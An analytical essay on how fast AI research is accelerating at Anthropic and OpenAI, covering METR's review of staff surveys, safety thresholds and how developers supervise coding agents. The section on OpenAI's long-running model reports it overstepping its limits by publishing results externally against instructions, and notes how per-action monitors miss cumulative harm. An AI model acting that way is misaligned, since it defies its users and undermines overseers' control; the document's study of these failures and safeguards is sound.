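Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a mistake in how Claude judges its own role would affect the result. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the first 26% was.

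### How 12x and 2x could both be true

Individuals can become much faster without the company doing the same. Suppose that a share f of the work goes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by:

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law in computer science gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster. If AI makes that part 12 times faster, the whole project goes twice as fast when the part accounts for about 55% of the original time. On a 100-day project, AI would cut 55 days of work to less than five and leave the other 45 unchanged, for a total of about 50 days.

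The other 45 days might be spent waiting for experiments to run, reviewing results or deciding what to do next. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, those 45 days would limit the overall speedup to about 2.2x, so a much larger speedup would require AI to help with more of the work. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

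The formula also suggests that the work Claude leads can't alone account for a doubling. If that work would have taken 26% of the time before AI, and Claude now did it instantly, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from work that people lead with AI's help. This fits what METR heard from staff, although Anthropic's index may not measure shares of time this way.

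None of this confirms the 12x figure, because a 3x gain on 75% of the work, or a 4x gain on two-thirds of it, would also double the company's speed. Staff could have exaggerated their productivity gain fourfold, and METR would still have measured the same progress.

The formula also leaves out several things that matter:

- **Overlapping work.** People can start other jobs while an experiment runs, so the slow parts don't always hold everything up.
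- **Task substitution.** Some of the 12x may come from extra work that is worth less.
- **Differences between staff.** The 12x came from people using the strongest internal model, and others in the company may gain less.
- **Delays.** The polls describe October 2026, whereas METR's 1.9x describes progress since October 2025. Faster research in October may not show up in test scores until later models are finished.

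AI research depends on computing power as well as people, so making the staff faster does not speed up research by the same factor. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt: if computing power stays the same, multiplying the speed of the staff by U multiplies the overall pace of research by U^0.55. Under this rule, a real 12x gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's confidence interval. Working backwards from the 1.7x that METR's estimates attribute to AI gives a gain of about 2.6x for the staff, very close to the 2.5x that Kwa got from code counts instead of test scores.

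The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and Kwa's covers the spring while METR's covers the year to October. The exponent of 0.55 is also an assumption. Still, if the rule is roughly right, the progress METR measured implies that staff were far less than 12 times as productive.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answers were 30% of a team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These give rough estimates of how much agents raise productivity. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The same calculation for computing power gives 1.4 times (1/0.7).

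These figures are much lower than the 4x or 12x from Anthropic, even though both groups have excellent tools at leading AI companies. The models and dates differ, and researchers at OpenAI may have assumed that they could still use weaker agents. But the form of the question probably matters too. The median researcher at OpenAI would give up four out of ten colleagues to keep the tool. It's easy to say that a tool makes you ten times as productive, but someone who believes that should be willing to give up nine.

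In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

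That last result shows how much help a successful agent still needed. A survey would tend to miss this, since people who remember that the job got done may forget how often they corrected the agent. But neither company's measure shows how much faster its research is going. OpenAI counts what agents can complete with help, and Anthropic's index estimates how much of the work Claude leads. Both companies also chose their own definitions and did their own measuring. METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is no similar outside estimate for OpenAI's research.

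### What insiders can see and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies can see models that the public can't. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration in progress from 1.7x, the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9x. It also made it much less plausible that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, which thezvi argues was a possible reading of the released models alone.

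*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside researchers mostly have test scores. These may not show how much work AI does in practice, or whether people can still oversee it. The paper proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of AI research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. If AI were replacing researchers, we would expect that share to rise. This measure would be a helpful check on staff surveys because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

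Insiders also have reasons to describe their tools favourably. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its staff's gains with the tool help advertise it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest stock offering ever. Employees who own shares would benefit if investors believed that the company's research was speeding up. People who have spent years building a tool may also overrate it for reasons unrelated to money.

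But the company doesn't always gain by claiming faster progress. Rapid acceleration could lead to stricter rules, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down while METR was still doing its assessment. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating. Anthropic's staff were reporting enormous gains at about the same time. METR's finding suggests that the company's publications don't all overstate its progress.

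Outside evaluators have fewer of these incentives, but they depend on the companies for access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have much the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

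That access could also help show how accurate the staff's estimates are. METR has seen surveys of how much each Anthropic team thinks AI helps, along with code counts for some research teams. If the teams that report the largest gains also increased their output the most, the surveys would be more credible. Code counts are a poor measure of value, so a better comparison would use the results of each team's experiments, judged by people who don't know how much AI the team used.

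## Staff opinion as evidence in safety assessments

Anthropic has also used its staff's opinions to help decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or analyse the risks further. Some thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Others concern how much AI contributes to the research that produces the next generation of AI, and Anthropic has assessed these partly by asking the people who do that research.

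### Why a safety policy covers the speed of research

According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic warned in a share prospectus it amended on 2 November 2026 that its models might improve faster than it can develop, test and introduce the safety measures to go with them. Suppose a thorough safety review takes three months. If AI doubles the pace of research, models will improve as much during the review as they used to in six months, so the findings will be more out of date by the time it ends. The effect can also compound because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a better model can do more of the work on its successor, which then arrives sooner and leaves less time to check that it's safe.

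Anthropic has defined the danger point in two ways. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it asked whether AI could fully automate research. Its later documents also cover "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. A company's research could go twice as fast while still depending on people, so the company could reach the second point without reaching the first.

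Automated tests could rule out full automation by earlier models, because a model that fails at tasks junior researchers find easy can't replace them. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score on all its tests of AI research ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. High scores didn't prove that a model could do the job, since the job includes things the tests leave out. Anthropic therefore gave more weight to the opinions of people who had used the model.

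### The surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

METR points out that the system cards for both models relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. The Opus 4.5 card reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among power users. Kwa used a rule in which the pace of research rises with staff speed to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, even a true 2x gain for every researcher would have made research only about 1.5x as fast. Staff would need a gain of about 3.5x for research to go twice as fast.

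Anthropic shared the questions from its staff survey on Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In the most important question, Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at the company, within three months. They were to assume modest improvements to the tools and software around the model.

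Eleven participants chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the Risk Report, Anthropic stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It concluded that the model wasn't close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. It also predicted that assessments like this would become much more ambiguous.

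### METR's review

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic hadn't shown it. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report.

One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. Suppose all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result, although a 40% chance of reaching the threshold would hardly justify calling the risk very low. Asking more people wouldn't have solved this, because 160 ticks in the same box would leave the same range. METR rated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse options as a significant one, which seems right.

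The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title included "ASL 4", a stricter tier of Anthropic's safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs to deciding whether that tier applied. The label on the key table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks it plausible that this influenced people, but nobody tested whether it did.

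Following up only with the five people who gave worrying answers is another possible source of bias. Suppose that six of the 16 had misread the question, and that three of them answered too high and three too low. By contacting only those with high answers, Anthropic would correct the first three and miss the other three, so the number of worrying answers could only fall. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so the selective follow-up is more a flaw in the method than evidence of a distorted result.

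One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted them in its claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR considered this claim inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. The missing answer probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, but METR learned about it only through correspondence with Anthropic, and readers of the Risk Report couldn't have noticed it.

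METR also doubts that staff can answer such questions accurately, given how badly developers judged their own speed in its 2025 trial. It especially doubts that they can judge the most a model could do when they haven't spent much time with it. The L4 question required that judgement, since respondents had to imagine what better tools might add to a new model.

Some of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. In its view, ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that AI research would be automated first. METR thinks this is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing AI with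 human experts in several sciences.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also privately shared other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

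This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company doesn't have months of public use to draw on when it first decides whether to release a model. It also has none for a model that it keeps for its own researchers, which may be the kind most likely to speed up AI research.

### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing answer, so it wrote two versions of the review. In the second, METR treats the correction as already made and drops one significant objection and one minor one. Both versions include the objections to the survey's options, wording and sample size. METR recommends the first version, which covers the original Risk Report.

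Anthropic's later assessments were broader. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a poll of 130 people, though that poll asked about output and had its own problems of definition. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic considered both replacement and acceleration. It judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. These changes addressed two of METR's complaints, but METR's review may not have prompted them, since the poll took place in March, before METR had finished.

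### Which way staff are likely to be wrong

If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, a model will look closer to the threshold than it is, and if they underestimate it, the model will look safer than it is. There is much better evidence for overestimates. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and reports of 12x gains at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with progress that is only about twice as fast.

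In the Mythos Preview assessment, staff reported a productivity gain of about 4x, which under the rule above would make research about 2.1 times as fast, enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic didn't accept that reading. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card's safety evaluations, it argued that a productivity gain doesn't translate one-to-one into faster progress, and it was confident that the gains it had seen came from human research. When Anthropic investigated early claims of large wins due to AI, they did not hold up.

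There is also evidence that the acceleration was underestimated, but more by the company and outside observers than by the staff who answered surveys. According to IT之家, Anthropic admitted in its November prospectus that it had failed to notice in time that its research had sped up greatly, and warned that this could happen again. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

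Individual employees may therefore have overestimated their own gains while the people interpreting the evidence underestimated the effect on the company. The two errors could be connected. If staff report enormous gains from every model and investigations keep finding smaller ones, a safety team will learn to discount staff reports, and may still do so when the acceleration is real. Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic, but it would explain how a company with such enthusiastic staff could be slow to notice that its research was speeding up.

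Staff might also have motives to play down what a model can do. Someone attached to a tool may not want to give an answer that delays its release or restricts how they can use it, though attachment could just as easily make them overrate it. Pride in their own skill could also lead researchers to underrate a model, by defining their job as whatever the model still does badly. Both motives are plausible, but Anthropic's surveys provide no direct evidence of either. Some of the five people who were asked again became more pessimistic about Opus 4.6, which could reflect pride, a wish to please or more careful thought.

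Pressure to release models is easier to document, at least as a company motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company with that plan has a reason to avoid findings that would slow it down, although the share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to emphasize the acceleration.

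Researchers could test for these motives by telling a random half of respondents that high estimates may lead to stronger safeguards, and telling the other half nothing about how the company will use the survey. If the first group gave lower estimates, that would suggest staff were taking the consequences into account.

### The dispute over the acceleration threshold

During 2026 Anthropic moved from ruling out the danger to saying that it had reached the threshold.

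| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report, covering Opus 4.6 | Not close to fully automating AI research |
| June | Mythos 5 system card | Well below its human engineers |
| July | Opus 5 system card | Below the acceleration threshold |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained 2x acceleration due to AI |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | May soon meet the threshold |
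| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model doesn't meet it, but that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, based on expected future models |

Outside evidence supported the earlier judgements. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic said the model's abilities were on the expected trendline and METR's testing was consistent with its conclusion. By September the margin was much smaller. Mowshowitz says the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

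On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

Whether she was right depends partly on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's central estimates imply that AI alone had raised the pace by about 1.7x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the total would have to be 2.25x for AI alone to reach 2x, because 80% of a 125% increase is 100%. That total is within METR's confidence interval but above its central estimate of 1.9x, so her reading is plausible, but METR's published numbers don't establish it. Those numbers may also understate AI's effect by October, because METR thinks AI's contribution grew over time, according to The Indian Express.

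*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 10 November filing, in which the company said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company said the decision didn't rest on what it had observed from current models. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic's policy covers acceleration that its specialists anticipate as well as acceleration they observe. The company could therefore declare the threshold met without agreeing that it had already crossed it by November.

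In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judges that this model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with the judgement about the model. He acknowledges that METR's estimate applies to a newer internal model, but says that the two models are reasonably close in ability. METR had also tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version.

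Assessing one model at a time can also miss cumulative speedups. If three models in a row each make research 26% faster, none comes near to doubling the pace, but together they do, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. A company that asks whether each new model has doubled the pace by itself could keep correctly answering no while its research becomes several times as fast. The company-wide determination of 10 November avoids this problem.

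Some researchers doubt METR's finding itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, describes objections from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were both giving their own views. They criticised a lack of rigour, which the author attributes largely to Anthropic's redactions, or pointed out that spending on computing power was growing even faster than the models' capabilities. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That answers only part of the objection about computing power, because a company also needs it to run experiments and agents.

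After METR's report came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees the scaling policy, said the company planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. It would cover the speed of progress inside Anthropic and where the company stands against its policy, according to the statement in ETV Bharat. The analysis would be most useful if it included the forecasts behind the 10 November decision, because outsiders can't check a judgement about future models without them.

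Rodriguez says that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic had also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. A false alarm would cause delays roughly like these, whereas missing a real acceleration could leave a company with safeguards that are too weak for its models.

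### Better surveys

METR's proposals would fix many of the faults it found. It suggests adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. Percentages would also let Anthropic check people's accuracy later, because the L4 question was a three-month forecast. If someone gave a 40% chance for each of ten models, and none could replace a junior researcher three months later, that person was probably too alarmed. But Anthropic would need many forecasts before it could trust anyone's record, because someone who always said 1% would look well calibrated until a model could replace a junior researcher.

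METR also wants neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access people had to the model and for how long. A company could also fix the follow-up problem simply, by contacting all respondents or a random selection of them and publishing their answers from before and after the follow-up.

METR recommends that productivity surveys ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed. It guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. That would overstate the gain for anyone who has moved towards tasks that AI makes quick, like the developer with the little-needed dashboard.

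METR also suggests asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, before asking individual engineers. A manager can compare several people's results over time and doesn't experience how easy each task feels with an agent. METR expects their answers to be less biased, but this is untested. Managers may have their own reasons to report success, especially if they argued for the budget.

Surveying the same people again would provide another check on their answers. Someone who predicts in March that AI will make their work 2.5 times as valuable a year later can say the next March whether it has. A large mismatch would be a reason to doubt their answers, but a match wouldn't prove them right, because both numbers are opinions. METR would also like the same survey to be run at several AI companies, whose current figures are hard to compare because they come from different questions.

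However it is collected, staff opinion is not sufficient evidence by itself. METR recommends that Anthropic also report measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability) and spending on different parts of AI research. If staff say that research has doubled in speed but algorithmic efficiency is improving no faster than before, either the staff are wrong or something else is holding progress back.

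### The case for outside evaluators

Most AI research happens inside companies, so outsiders have difficulty judging how fast it is going. McCandlish gives this as a reason for letting evaluators in, and argues that more access can give them a clearer picture. METR's two investigations support him. METR could question Anthropic about the survey, which is how it found the miscounted answer. It could also compare the August report with private data, which showed that the report understated the acceleration.

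Outside evaluators are less likely to share the staff's attachment to the product, but they can make mistakes too. METR's team was surprised by the acceleration it found. The team has good evidence for doubting self-reports, but that doubt may also have made it slower to believe that the gains were real.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish. For the review of the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, though it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic made no redactions. METR described the process as a pilot and said it wanted future publication reviews to allow only redactions, not a veto. Under the access arrangement of October 2026, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk.

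Outside review may not be requested, or may finish after a model is released. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August risk report but hadn't done so. He also notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use. Evaluators who work inside the company could examine a staff survey early enough for the answers to affect the release decision.

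## How enthusiasm affects what agents are allowed to do at work

Every day, developers decide which actions an agent can take without asking, how closely to read its work and when to release it. Enthusiasm could make them less cautious. If they trust a tool more because they love it, they could let it do more and check it less, so more of its mistakes would get through. There is good evidence that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience, and that people are bad at checking individual actions. The evidence that enthusiasm causes either of these is much weaker.

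### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approve to skip these requests. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

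Interruptions also rose with experience. People with about ten sessions stopped Claude partway through its work in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic thinks this is because beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that those users were paying attention.

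The Decoder is more sceptical of the same figures, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let 91% of turns run without interrupting. The rise in interruptions may also exaggerate how much they supervise, because beginners can stop an action by refusing permission. Suppose a beginner gets two permission requests per turn and refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic later reported for Claude Code. They would refuse at least once in about 6% of turns. If they also interrupt 5% of turns, they step in on up to 11%, compared with 9% for an experienced user who auto-approves everything and only interrupts. Unless Anthropic counts refusals as interruptions, its figures are compatible with experienced users supervising slightly less overall.

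The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. AI mania should be easiest to find among these users. They used auto-approve the most, but they also interrupted more than beginners did, which doesn't fit simple complacency.

Some of their trust is probably deserved, because the models improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in an interview on Willison's blog that with an early model she read every permission request extremely carefully and often said no, but that she now delegates much more of the routine work.

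Much of the supervision also happens after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, mostly by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. Checking afterwards works well for code, which a developer can revise before committing, but it is too late for an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, but at that rate an agent taking 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

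### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a rate of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to think about the larger decisions. This is consistent with another Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, which found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

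A better test is to give people a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated filter, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

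The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and developers would probably take more care with their own company's database. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default, and the company benefits when customers let agents run for longer. Still, even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss most of them.

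These testers had no obvious reason to love the tool, which suggests that people can approve dangerous actions without enthusiasm. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures either, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more requests, they missed about 95%. If developers' checking also gets worse during long sessions at work, compulsive use could reduce safety just by making sessions longer, and people still prompting late at night would be among the worst placed to check what the agent does.

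Many users have stopped checking individual requests. Before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Whether that makes things less safe depends on what replaces the human. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The people and tasks in the two groups may have differed, and flagged sessions aren't typical. Anthropic also concedes in its earlier post that the filter is arguably worse than a person who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people do.

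### Usage targets and token leaderboards

Developers don't always choose how much to use agents. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Some ran pointless tasks to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. One employee said there was "just so much pressure to use these tools". Amazon said the figures wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway.

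The tool they used, MeshClaw, lets employees create agents that can deploy code, sort email and work in apps such as Slack. An employee who creates one just to use up tokens may be giving it real powers for a task nobody needs, and has little reason to check the result. This would be a careless decision about permissions, but pressure would explain it better than enthusiasm would.

Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee, on their own initiative, built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked AI use across the company of more than 85,000 people and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who burn tokens on purpose to meet measures of AI use. Someone near the top of such a list could be an enthusiast, a person who enjoys winning or a worried employee, so, as in Atlassian's survey, the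 amount of use doesn't show the reason for it.

Enthusiasm and pressure from managers aren't fully separate, because an enthusiastic executive can turn a personal habit of using AI tools into a target for thousands of employees. Those employees then behave like enthusiasts whatever they think of the tools. Because the target produced some of their use, that use gives the executive poor evidence that the tools are worth having.

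Amazon has since replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", which concerns how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Meta's leaderboard is reportedly gone as well. A sharp fall in token use after these changes would suggest that pressure drove much of it, while little change would suggest that most people had their own reasons. Amazon's new measure still rewards AI use, though, so its figures wouldn't clearly show which motive was stronger. If it counts deployments, as the name suggests, it could also move the pressure from running agents to releasing their code, where careless decisions matter more.

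### "AI psychosis" as a charge against companies

Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who co-founded the infrastructure software company HashiCorp, has said that whole companies are under "AI psychosis", meaning that they have become unable to think sensibly about AI. Clinicians also use the phrase to express concern about delusions, and developers use it to joke about sleepless nights.

People who replied to Hashimoto disagreed about what he was criticising. One was fairly sure he meant companies that let AI think and make decisions for them, and saw nothing wrong with using it to write code. Another warned that changes made by AI would eventually cause more defects than they fixed. Someone answered sarcastically that AI would then match human performance on large software systems.

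The warning about defects depends on how many new bugs each fix introduces, which companies could measure. Suppose agents fix 100 bugs a week. If each fix introduces 0.2 new bugs on average, the software ends the week with 80 fewer bugs. If each introduces 1.1, it ends with ten more, and using more agents makes things worse. A company that counted only fixes would see the same productivity in both cases. He and colleagues found no sign that AI was making things worse in this way at the business software company they studied, at least judging by the bugs that developers had found.

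Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, has made a similar charge against other chief executives, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was producing returns. This could mean that some executives' belief in AI no longer depends on results. But Sam Altman and others argue that some companies use AI as an excuse for job cuts they wanted to make anyway, and executives who do that may not believe in AI at all.

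Hashimoto's charge is hard to test as he states it, because a company may dismiss its critics whether it is right about AI or deluded. Its response to bad news would be more informative. Amazon dropped its token ranking after employees gamed it, which an organisation incapable of hearing criticism presumably wouldn't have done. A company that kept raising its usage targets while outages increased would fit his description much better.

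### The burden on open-source maintainers

One developer's enthusiasm can also create work for other people. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Ronacher, who maintains several projects himself, complains in *Agent Psychosis* that a pull request can be produced with a minute of prompting but takes many times longer to review honestly.

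The *SWE-chat* logs suggest what an unfiltered contribution might contain. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, because the agents rewrote some of it and the developers threw away more. A contributor who forwards an agent's first attempt without reading it leaves the maintainer to decide which code to keep.

Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week to review pull requests and spends half an hour on each, which is enough time for ten. If agents raise the number of submissions to 30, the maintainer can spend ten minutes on each, leave 20 waiting or reject some without a proper look. The first choice lets more mistakes through, and the last will reject some good work. The business software company had a similar problem and relied more on AI reviewers. Volunteers can do that too, but they would be trusting one agent to check another in software that many people depend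 on.

Easy code generation does create this burden, but the burden alone isn't good evidence of enthusiasm. Someone who can't stop prompting may submit code they haven't read, but so may someone who wants to fix their own problem or show an employer a contribution.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Staff at AI companies can become attached to models that nobody outside has. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company took one away from its users. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry, a result OpenAI announced about two months earlier. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company.

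During that use, the model sometimes pursued its tasks in ways its users hadn't allowed. In one case, it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught failures like these. Many safety controls for AI assistants also judge one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can add up to something the user would have refused.

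OpenAI therefore paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The published evidence for restoring access is fairly thin. OpenAI replayed a small number of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. The account includes no outside judgment of whether this was enough.

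OpenAI attributes the pause to what the model did and doesn't say how keen staff were to keep using it, so it's unclear whether enthusiasm delayed the pause or hastened the return. The episode does show that a company can withdraw a valuable tool from its own researchers after a warning.

Enthusiasm may have more influence on how strict the monitor stays. OpenAI says its first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and it has been adjusting them to interrupt people less without making them weaker. A user who likes the model will notice every false alarm and may complain. They usually won't notice a dangerous action that the monitor misses, so complaints will mostly create pressure to loosen the monitor.

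### Heavy users who are alarmed

Many staff at AI companies are very worried about AI, whereas we would expect them to be among the least worried if using agents heavily made people complacent. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

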